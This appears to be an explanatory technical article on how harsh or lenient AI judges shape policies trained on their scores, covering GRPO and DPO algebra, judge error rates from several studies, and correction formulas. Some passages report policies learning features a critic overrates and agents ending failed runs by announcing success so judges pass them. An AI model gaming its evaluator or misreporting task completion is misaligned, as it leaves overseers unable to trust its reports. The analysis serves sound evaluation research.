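# How a biased AI critic shapes the policy it trains over many iterations

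## The feedback loop and what it means for a critic to lean

A large language model first learns to predict text, then learns from feedback on its own answers in a stage called post-training. People used to supply most of that feedback, for instance by marking which of two answers they preferred. Human marking is slow and expensive, so developers now often give the job to another language model or to the model being trained. If the marking model is consistently too harsh or too generous, the model that learns from it may pick up the error, be unaffected by it, or amplify it with each round.

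An experiment at Meta shows this arrangement in a simple form. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, on 30,823 prompts from two public collections. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer separately in whole numbers from 1 to 5, using the user's message and a written marking guide (a rubric), and gave its reasons. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, then adjusted the small model's weights to make answers that scored above the average for their group of eight more likely and those below it less likely. The adjusted model wrote eight answers to each of the next prompts, and the process repeated for 1,000 steps.

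The *policy* is the model being trained. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *critic* is the model that evaluates those responses, called a *judge* when it gives only a score or a verdict. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "critic" differently, for a value model that predicts how much reward the policy will earn. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the word in this second sense when it describes an algorithm that forgoes the critic. The algorithm drops the value model but still needs something to score the answers.

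The *reward* is the number the critic assigns. The *true reward* is the number a perfect evaluator would have assigned, and the update doesn't use it. The designer partly decides what counts as perfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, gives the example of a correct answer reached through flawed steps. Approving it is an error if the designer cares about the reasoning rather than just the answer.

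An answer's *advantage* is how much better it scored than a baseline. The Meta loop uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also samples eight answers per prompt, gives the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The mean is 0.675, so the six answers at 0.8 become more likely and the answer at 0.6 becomes less likely, even though 0.6 is not a very low score. If all eight had received 0.8, none would have had an advantage and the policy would have learned nothing from that prompt. A critic that gives nearly every answer the same score has reached *saturation*.

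Many loops also penalize the policy for moving away from an *anchor*, a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, uses a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the anchor's. In the paper's iterative version, the current policy becomes the new anchor at the start of each iteration, so the penalty restrains the policy's movement within an iteration but not its total movement over many.

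### Four kinds of loop

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), the critic gives preferences or scores. Usually it reads two responses and picks the better one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes an early case, Constitutional AI, in which the critic uses a written list of principles to pick, for example, the less harmful response. These picks train a reward model, a separate network that turns preferences into a number, and the policy trains against that number. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also covers a direct version, in which the critic scores responses during training without a reward model. The Meta loop uses this version. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the AI's probability of preferring one response to another replaces the human's. The policy's new weights carry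 over to the next round, as does the reward model, if there is one, along with any errors in the labels that trained it.

In *self-refinement*, a model drafts an answer, a critic comments on it, and the model rewrites the draft using the comments. The model's weights don't change, and only text carries over to the next round, namely the new draft and often the earlier comments. *CriticGen* (2026) describes a system that tailors marking criteria to each answer. For each criterion, its critic produces a score, its reasoning, a suggested revision and a refined answer. The critic may be a separate model, as in the judge-guided revision that Zhang and colleagues study, or the same model that wrote the draft. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that critique their own drafts, and defines self-bias as a model's tendency to favour its own output.

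In *self-rewarding training*, one network is both the policy and the critic, so every update to the policy also changes the critic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes such a design for tasks that no simple program can check. The policy network evaluates answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and writing together, with a small set of human annotations as outside help. The critic gives scores or preferences, as in RLAIF, but both the writer and the judge have changed by the next round. *Coupling*, the degree to which the critic's errors depend on the policy's own beliefs, is highest in this design because a model that has a fact wrong is liable both to write the mistake and to approve it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* includes an intermediate case, where the critic is the same checkpoint (saved copy) from which the policy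 starts.

In *iterated filtering and distillation*, the critic only has to keep or discard answers. A model generates candidate answers, the critic discards some, and a model learns to imitate the rest. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the model that generates the outputs is the teacher. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on a digital avatar agent called TaoLive, uses DeepSeek-V4-pro as the teacher, one judge to filter its candidates, and a separate judge to give rewards in reinforcement learning. The filtered dataset carries over from each round, as does the model trained on it. If that model generates the next batch, the critic's earlier rejections also affect which candidates the critic receives.

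### Harshness, leniency and three forms of lean

A critic has a *lean* when its errors run systematically in one direction. A harsh critic scores below the true reward, and a lenient critic scores above it. Human examiners of student essays can lean too, and researchers in educational measurement have long studied this as severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies the term to language models and defines it as a systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. Whether a critic counts as harsh or lenient therefore depends on the reference. Sunkavalli uses pooled human scores for one set of essays, and a different panel of humans would give a different zero point.

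Measurement theorists separate the strictness of the examiner from the quality of the work and the difficulty of the task with a family of equations called Rasch models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to language models that rate summaries from 1 to 5. The logarithm of the odds that a summary gets the mark c + 1 rather than c is

θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

where θ is the summary's quality, ρ the critic's severity, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension in question, and τ_c the height of the step from c to c + 1. Suppose the other terms cancel, so that a critic with ρ = 0 is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. A critic with ρ = 1 then gives the 4 with odds of about 0.37 to 1, or in 27 of every 100 cases where it gives one of the two marks. A single ρ describes a critic that is equally strict with everything. It cannot describe one that is strict only with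 certain texts, and *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies a Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments, treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept under measurement, with no adjustment of the model to hide it.

A critic can lean in three ways, each with a different effect on how it ranks answers. A *level shift* moves all scores by the same amount. If three answers have true rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, a critic that is harsh by 0.2 scores them 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, so their order and spacing stay the same.

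A *threshold shift* moves the pass mark. If the correct pass mark is 0.6, two of the three answers should pass, but a critic that effectively applies a pass mark of 0.8 passes only one. Zhang and colleagues create threshold shifts deliberately by asking for verdicts on the same answers under conservative, neutral and permissive decision rules. A level shift becomes a threshold shift when a fixed pass mark is applied to the scores. For example, the harsh critic in the last paragraph gives the middle answer 0.5, which fails at a pass mark of 0.6.

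A *feature-dependent lean* affects only responses with some property, so it can change how responses rank. If a critic adds 0.3 to any answer that begins with "Certainly", a 0.7 answer that begins with the word beats a 0.9 answer that doesn't. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) build graders of this kind for controlled experiments. One approves any output that contains a chosen keyword, and another rejects correct answers if they are in English. In practice, the property is often one that tends to accompany quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists examples from reward models and judges, including length, agreement with the user, and an answer's position and style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges of code that overvalue clean structure and descriptive comments and underweight faults that show up when the program runs. In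 one example, the judge gave a score of 4 out of 5 and a human gave it 2.

The critic's instructions can also cause such a lean. One of the Meta rubrics, for the value of social harmony, says the best responses "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". If the true reward puts accuracy first, a judge that applies this rubric perfectly is still too lenient towards responses that leave such errors uncorrected.

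### Counting errors, and telling lean from noise

A critic that answers only yes or no can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a bad response that the critic approves, the typical error of a lenient critic. A *false negative* is a good response that the critic rejects, the typical error of a harsh one. The table gives invented results for two critics that grade the same 100 responses, 60 good and 40 bad.

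| | Lenient critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers approved | 57 | 33 |
| Good answers rejected (false negatives) | 3 | 27 |
| Bad answers approved (false positives) | 20 | 4 |
| Bad answers rejected | 20 | 36 |
| Share of good answers approved | 95% | 55% |
| Share of bad answers approved | 50% | 10% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

*Youden's index*, or J, is the share of good answers approved minus the share of bad answers approved. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to summarise how well a grader separates good answers from bad. At J = 1 the grader is perfect, at J = 0 it does no better than chance, and below 0 it approves bad answers more often than good ones. J does not show which way a grader leans, so the two critics in the table have the same J even though they lean in opposite directions. Seeing the lean requires both shares, which is why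 *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, plots the share of successes each judge recognises against the share of failures it recognises. On that plot, the lenient critic would be at 95% and 50%, and the harsh one at 55% and 90%.

A critic's score is roughly the true reward, plus the lean, plus random noise that changes from one call to the next. Averaging many calls reduces the noise but not the lean, so the average is steadier than a single score but still off by the lean.

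For yes-or-no verdicts, Egashira and colleagues distinguish random from systematic errors by what the errors depend on. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is good or bad, and their rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on the prompt and the content of the response, so their rates can move as the policy changes. Random errors can still lean in one direction. If the lenient critic in the table approved half of the bad answers by coin toss, most of its errors would still be wrong approvals, but the policy could do nothing to make a particular bad answer more likely to pass. The table would look the same if the 20 bad answers it approved were exactly those containing some stock phrase. But if the policy then came to use that phrase in every answer, the false positive rate would rise from 50% to 100%, whereas with the coin toss it would stay at 50%.

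### When a lean grows or shrinks

Tracking a critic's lean over repeated rounds requires two averages over the policy's current outputs, the critic's score and the true reward. The gap is the difference between them. *Amplification* means that the gap moves further from zero with each round, and *correction* means that it moves closer to zero. In self-refinement, the rounds are successive drafts. In self-rewarding training, the critic also changes between rounds, so its score can change even on old answers.

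The gap has to be read alongside the true reward, because the gap alone doesn't show whether the policy has improved. In the table, 60 of the 100 answers are good. The lenient critic approves 77, a gap of 17 points, and the harsh critic approves 37, a gap of 23 points in the other direction. Suppose the policy improves until 90 answers are good, and both critics keep the same error rates. The lenient critic now approves about 90, so its gap nearly disappears. The harsh critic approves about 50, so its gap widens to about 40 points even though the policy got better. A gap can also grow without any improvement if the policy learns to produce whatever feature the critic overrates.

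Researchers need a source for the true reward, and some sources are better than others. Egashira and colleagues train on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer exactly. Open-ended answers can't be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues take the majority vote of three stronger models as the correct verdict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a separate grader with notes on whether each user's claim is valid, and in one check it matched the majority label of three human markers on 275 of 299 items. The TaoLive team excludes its reward judge from the panel that does the final evaluation. Separate models can still share a lean, however, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

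## How strict or lenient AI judges are when measured

When people check the verdicts of AI judges, they find that most judges lean lenient and a few lean strongly strict. The broadest recent evidence comes from *OSReward*, a 2026 benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *OSReward* had agents from four model families attempt tasks on websites, Android phones, Windows and Ubuntu, and kept 1,019 recorded runs of up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. In the final labels, 43% of the runs were successes.

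Twenty-seven models then judged the same runs. Each model saw the agent's written reasoning and actions for the whole run, plus the last five screenshots, and labeled the run a success or a failure. A harsh judge has low *success recall*, the share of real successes it accepts. A lenient judge has low *fail recall*, the share of real failures it rejects.

Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was the most accurate judge, accepting 91.1% of successes and catching 88.9% of failures. Most of the others were lenient. GPT-4o accepted 96.8% of successes but caught only 69.0% of failures, and Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, accepted 99.8% of successes but caught only 46.3% of failures. Far fewer were strict. GPT-5.2 caught 92.2% of failures but accepted only 73.0% of successes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was also strict, but less so. For 23 of the 27 judges, the share of successes accepted was higher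 than the share of failures caught.

In the same study, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. Part of this imbalance arises because more runs failed than succeeded. A judge with the same error rate on both kinds of run would still show a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all errors.

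The likely cause is that the judges rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Removing the agent's reasoning and action text flipped 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots flipped only 5 to 7%, no more than the 6 to 9% that flipped when the same judge saw the same run again with some randomness in its output. An agent that ends a failed run by announcing success therefore has a good chance of passing. The judges share this bias, which depends on what the agent writes. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge, because they tended to go wrong on the same runs.

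The judges' biases were stronger on 284 hard runs, most of which had divided the human labellers. GPT-4o caught only 17.2% of failures, down from 69.0%, and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5%, down from 46.3%, though both still accepted more than 90% of successes. GPT-5.2 became stricter and accepted only 30.2% of successes. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed balanced, correctly judging about 70% of successes and about 70% of failures. The team picked these runs because their records were deceptive, so the figures don't represent a typical workload.

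### Ranking answers and placing the pass mark

A judge that is too strict or too lenient could still rank answers correctly. *OSReward* tested this on 440 successful runs that people had rated for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request. Judges rated the same runs, and the paper reports their macro-recall and AUC. Macro-recall is how often a judge gives the right level, averaged over the levels, and AUC is how often it ranks the better of two runs higher. GPT-5.5 got 63.5% on macro-recall and 66.7% on AUC, and the paper concludes that judges rank quality better than they score it.

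These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash shows no gap, and the two scores have different baselines, because a judge that gave every run the same rating would get 50% on AUC but only about 42% on macro-recall. The clearer result is that judges gave nearly every run the top rating for matching the request.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence from an earlier experiment with trivia questions. Eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs marked nine other models' answers to 400 questions, with access to the reference answers. One judge, Mistral 7B, agreed with the human markers only moderately, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the humans agreed with their own majority at 0.96. Yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, so its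 errors left the order almost unchanged, as a uniform shift in scores would.

That result is based on averages over 400 answers, and averaging cancels much of the noise in single verdicts. A training loop usually compares a few answers to one prompt, so a judge that ranks models well may still rank those answers badly.

### A measure of leniency

Thakur and colleagues also proposed a way to separate how lenient a judge is from how good it is. In their model, a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P_c. The rest of the time it ignores the quality of the answer and says "correct" with probability P_+. This gives

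share of good answers approved = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

share of bad answers approved = (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves P_c, so P_c is Youden's index. P_+, the lean, equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. A judge with P_+ = 0.5 therefore errs at the same rate on good and bad answers, and a judge with a higher P_+ is lenient.

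GPT-4 Turbo had a P_c of 0.87 and a P_+ of 0.69, so it approved about 96% of good answers and 9% of bad ones. Llama 2 70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P_+ of 0.99, so it approved almost all good answers but also a third of the bad ones. Seven of the eight judges for which the paper gives these figures had a P_+ above 0.5.

The paper also reports that the judges closest to the human markers tended to make more false negatives than false positives. This is compatible with the earlier finding because it compares the number of errors, not the error rates. If 80 of 100 answers are good, GPT-4 Turbo's rates produce about three false negatives and two false positives, even though a bad answer is more than twice as likely as a good one to get the wrong verdict. Unlike P_+, error counts depend on how many good answers the judge sees.

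The model's weak point is that it treats the judge's errors as random, when they depended on the kind of mistake in the answer. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". P_+ averages over these cases, so the same judge would be more lenient towards a policy whose mistakes became vaguer.

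### Judges that lean harsh

The clearest counter-example is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that it approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The test used about 1,500 answers to school-level problems, half of which the researchers had made wrong by changing numbers. These rates depend on the cut-off the researchers used to turn scores into verdicts, and a lower one would have made the model less harsh. Altered numbers may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes by itself, in which case 2.0% is an underestimate. A second mathematics reward model, tested the same way, approved 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of right ones. A reward model for code approved 53% of wrong programs.

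Ordinary checking programs, which compare an answer with a key by fixed rules, also tend to be harsh. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which such a program rejected 10.4% of right answers and approved no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of the programs' wrong rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. For example, a program may reject "0.5" if the key lists "1/2". A language model usually recognizes that the two are equal, but it can also accept an argument that only sounds right.

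Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs toward strictness or leniency depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. Some programs are lenient, such as unit tests, which approve faulty code whenever they don't exercise the fault.

The table puts judges from these studies on one scale, using the published figures to calculate any that were missing. Youden's index isn't comparable between tasks because the trivia judges had an answer key and the computer-use judges did not.

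| Judge and task | Source | Good approved | Bad approved | J (or P_c) | P_+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer use | *OSReward* | 99.8% | 53.7% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, trivia | Thakur and colleagues | 99.7% | 33.7% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, computer use | *OSReward* | 96.8% | 31.0% | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, trivia | Thakur and colleagues | 96.0% | 9.0% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
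| RM-Mistral-7B, code | *Noise-corrected GRPO* | 76.7% | 53.0% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer use | *OSReward* | 91.1% | 11.1% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2, computer use | *OSReward* | 73.0% | 7.8% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM-7B, trivia | Thakur and colleagues | 74.1% | 6.1% | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | *Noise-corrected GRPO* | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are a real pair of judges with nearly the same J and opposite leans.

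### Recovering true accuracy from a pass rate

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect from a reported score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula uses the medical names for the two recalls. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge approves, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then

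pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

and solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and the model it grades is right half the time, the judge correctly approves 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of all answers and wrongly approves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the pass rate is 0.60. The formula gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the model's true accuracy.

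Whether the same judge overstates or understates a model's accuracy depends on how many of the model's answers are good. If the true accuracy is 0.9, the pass rate is 0.84, which is too low. Lee and colleagues show that the error changes sign at an accuracy of 0.75 for this judge. This crossover point is P_+, the false positive rate of 0.3 divided by the sum of 0.3 and 0.1. A judge with a P_+ of 0.91, such as GPT-4o in the table, overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 91%, while a judge with a P_+ of 0.05 understates it for nearly all models.

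The judge's errors also make progress look smaller than it is. When the model in the example improves from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 40 points, its pass rate rises from 0.60 to 0.84, a gain of 24. The ratio of the second gain to the first is Youden's index, here 0.6. The formula corrects for this by dividing by the index. It is unreliable for poor judges because their index is small, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

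Estimating those rates requires people to label a sample of answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a judge like the one in the example, with a pass rate of 0.3, about 200 labelled answers narrow the 95% confidence interval to a width of 0.1. They also show that the formula stays valid when the share of good answers changes between the labelled sample and the test. However, it can fail if the judge's error rates change.

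*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that condition on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw pass rates from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the formula magnified a gap that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide, too wide to use. A second judge showed the same pattern, with the corrected scores putting Gemma about 22 points behind.

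### Error rates change as the writer gets stronger

The biology result suggests that a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers as well as on the judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The judges had no reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges caught a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger writers, and this held in all three subjects. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once.

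Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often make surface mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can see without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. The deceptive runs in *OSReward* are similarly hard to judge because their records read like those of finished tasks.

A judge's strictness depends on how hard the problem is as well as on who wrote the answer. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare results, so on hard problems they may reject a right answer because their own is wrong. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study, a judge rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% on the hardest. The same judge can therefore be lenient towards a strong writer's mistakes and harsh towards correct answers to hard problems.

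A developer who audits a judge before training measures it on the starting policy's answers. Suppose the audit finds a specificity of 0.68, and the specificity later falls to 0.17 while the sensitivity stays at 0.95. If half of the policy's answers are right at both times, the pass rate still climbs from about 0.64 to 0.89. If the developer then applies the correction formula with the old rates, the estimated accuracy is 0.90, which is even further from the true figure of 0.5.

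This example assumes that a policy changes during training in the same way that Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B, but Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, not one model over time. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measures this drift directly during reinforcement learning. The closest result in their survey comes from training on medical questions with a weak judge and a written rubric. During training, the share of newly credited rubric points that the answers hadn't earned rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. An audit before training is thus likely to overstate how many bad answers a judge will catch later, at least if the judge is weak compared with the policy. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

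## When a constant lean cancels out and when it does not

A critic that scores every answer two points too low can train exactly the same policy as a fair critic. Most training algorithms use only the differences between scores, so a constant error cancels. The error does affect training when some part of the loop depends on the scores themselves, for example when the marking scale has a minimum or answers must reach a fixed pass mark.

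### The algebra of a level shift

Rad and colleagues write the advantage that GRPO gives to an answer with reward r as

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a critic adds the same amount c to the true reward of every answer to a prompt, with c negative for a harsh critic. The group's mean also moves by c, so each answer's distance from the mean stays the same:

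(r + c) − (mean + c) = r − mean

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, so it doesn't change either when they all shift by the same amount. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Correct Is Not Enough* for any shift shared by all the answers to a prompt. The shift can differ between prompts, so a critic that is harsher on medical questions than on poems does no damage as long as it is equally harsh on all the answers to each prompt.

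Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged if ε is zero. A critic that squeezes its scores into the range 0.6 to 0.7 can therefore train the same policy as one that uses 0 to 1. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a version of GRPO without the division. In that version, a level shift still cancels, but squeezed scores produce smaller updates.

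Loops that train on preferences between pairs of answers lose the constant even earlier. Their reward models usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer a beats answer b is

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Adding c to both rewards changes nothing. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, its loss is

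−log σ( β log[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l) / π_ref(l)] )

where π is the policy, π_ref the anchor and β the strength of the anchor penalty. The critic's scores don't appear in this formula at all, only its choice of winner, and a shift that keeps the order keeps the choice.

An anchor penalty doesn't bring the constant back. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the standard formula for the policy that best trades reward against the penalty:

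π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c to every reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z by exp(c/β), and the two factors cancel.

### Scales with a floor and a ceiling

Real marking scales have ends, and a shifted score can't go past them. Suppose eight answers deserve 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. A critic that is harsh by two points gives them 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a critic that is lenient by two points gives them 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Of the 28 pairs of answers, 3 are tied under the true scores and 11 are tied under either critic. The harsh critic adds ties among the worst answers, and the lenient critic adds them among the best.

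The table shows the resulting advantages, using the sample standard deviation.

| True score | Answers | Advantage, fair critic | Harsh score | Advantage, harsh critic | Lenient score | Advantage, lenient critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.53 | 1 | −0.66 | 3 | −1.98 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.76 | 1 | −0.66 | 4 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.66 | 5 | +0.66 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.76 | 2 | +0.66 | 5 | +0.66 |
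| 5 | 1 | +1.53 | 3 | +1.98 | 5 | +0.66 |

The lenient critic trains the policy to avoid the worst answer, but it rewards mediocre and excellent answers equally. Under the harsh critic, only the excellent answer stands out, because a mediocre answer gets the same penalty as a terrible one.

Whether the harsh or the lenient critic does more harm depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose a weak policy's answers deserve 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The harsh critic gives all of them a 1, so the policy learns nothing, while the lenient critic gives 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, which preserves the order and spacing. Once the policy improves and its answers deserve 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the harsh critic gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which is as informative as the true scores, while the lenient critic gives every answer a 5.

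A lenient critic thus saturates as the policy improves. In this example, training stops once every answer deserves at least a 3, even if the answers could still improve. A harsh critic is least useful at the start, because it gives no signal until a group contains an answer that deserves a 4 or a 5. If the policy writes such an answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain one. After that, the harsh critic becomes more useful as the policy improves. Since most measured judges are lenient, saturation at the top of the scale is probably the more common problem.

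A fixed pass mark has a similar effect. With a pass mark of 4, a fair critic passes three of the eight answers in the table, the harsh critic none and the lenient critic seven. This can happen even if a critic doesn't shift every score by the same amount. Of the two invented critics described earlier, both with a Youden's index of 0.45, the lenient one approves 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, and the harsh one approves 55% and 10%. If 10% of a policy's answers are good, the lenient critic gives all eight answers the same verdict in about 1% of groups and the harsh critic in about 29%. If 90% are good, the lenient critic does so in about 45% of groups and the harsh one in under 1%. The calculation treats the verdicts as independent and every prompt as equally hard.

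When all but one of the answers in a group are tied, the remaining difference gets a very large weight. If a critic gives seven answers a 5 and one answer a 4, the last answer has an advantage of −2.47. A score of 1 would have given it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks along with the difference. *Many Right Answers* derives this for a single answer one step above seven tied answers, which gets +2.47. If the odd score was a random error by the critic, the policy makes a full-sized update on noise.

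Forcing a fully tied group to produce a signal doesn't help either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B by adding made-up zero rewards to groups in which every answer had succeeded, which gave the real answers positive advantages. The average score over eight tests was 38.7 with ordinary GRPO and between 32.9 and 36.6 with the added zeros. The added zeros raised the probability of every answer without providing any information about which was better.

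### What ties cost in training

Zhang and colleagues measured ties during real training runs. Their *tie rate* is the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards, and their *uniformity rate* is the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical or scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, for a total of eight settings. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained policy on two tests.

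One experiment compared two ways for the judge to check each answer against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven. The policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge but only three of eight with the weaker one, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

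The ratings were not more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts. With the stronger judge, measured accuracy fell in all four settings, even though the trained policies usually improved. The two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because a rating earns partial credit for being close. Still, the result fits the algebra, since a judge can rate every answer one point too high, and so be less accurate, yet keep the ordering that GRPO needs.

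Another experiment produced leniency as a side effect. To save computation, the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of making a separate call for each. This made the smaller judge more permissive at every position in the list. Ties became more common in seven of the eight settings, and uniform groups became more common in all eight. In the worst case, Qwen3-1.7B trained on science with the smaller judge, the tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6% and the uniformity rate from 2.6% to 33.8%. The policy's scores on the two science tests fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494. Separate calls gave the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

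Those losses are small for such a large rise in ties, and another run had no loss. When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts on medical answers without writing a critique, 69.4% of pairs were tied, compared with 34.8% when it wrote a critique first. The policy trained on verdicts alone scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, and the policy trained with critiques scored 0.261 and 0.321. A tied group wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction, so the remaining groups may be enough if training is long. The tie rates come from only the first 80 steps of one run per setting, before a lenient judge would have had much time to saturate.

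### Rewards without a matching baseline

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can run without a baseline, weighting each sampled answer by its raw score. A constant added to every score still cancels on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing up every answer in proportion to how often it appears changes nothing. The constant doesn't cancel within a small sample. With scores from 1 to 5, every sampled answer becomes more likely, even the worst, and the policy improves only because better answers get a bigger push. If a lenient critic adds 2 to every score, the best answer's push falls from five times the worst answer's to a little over twice.

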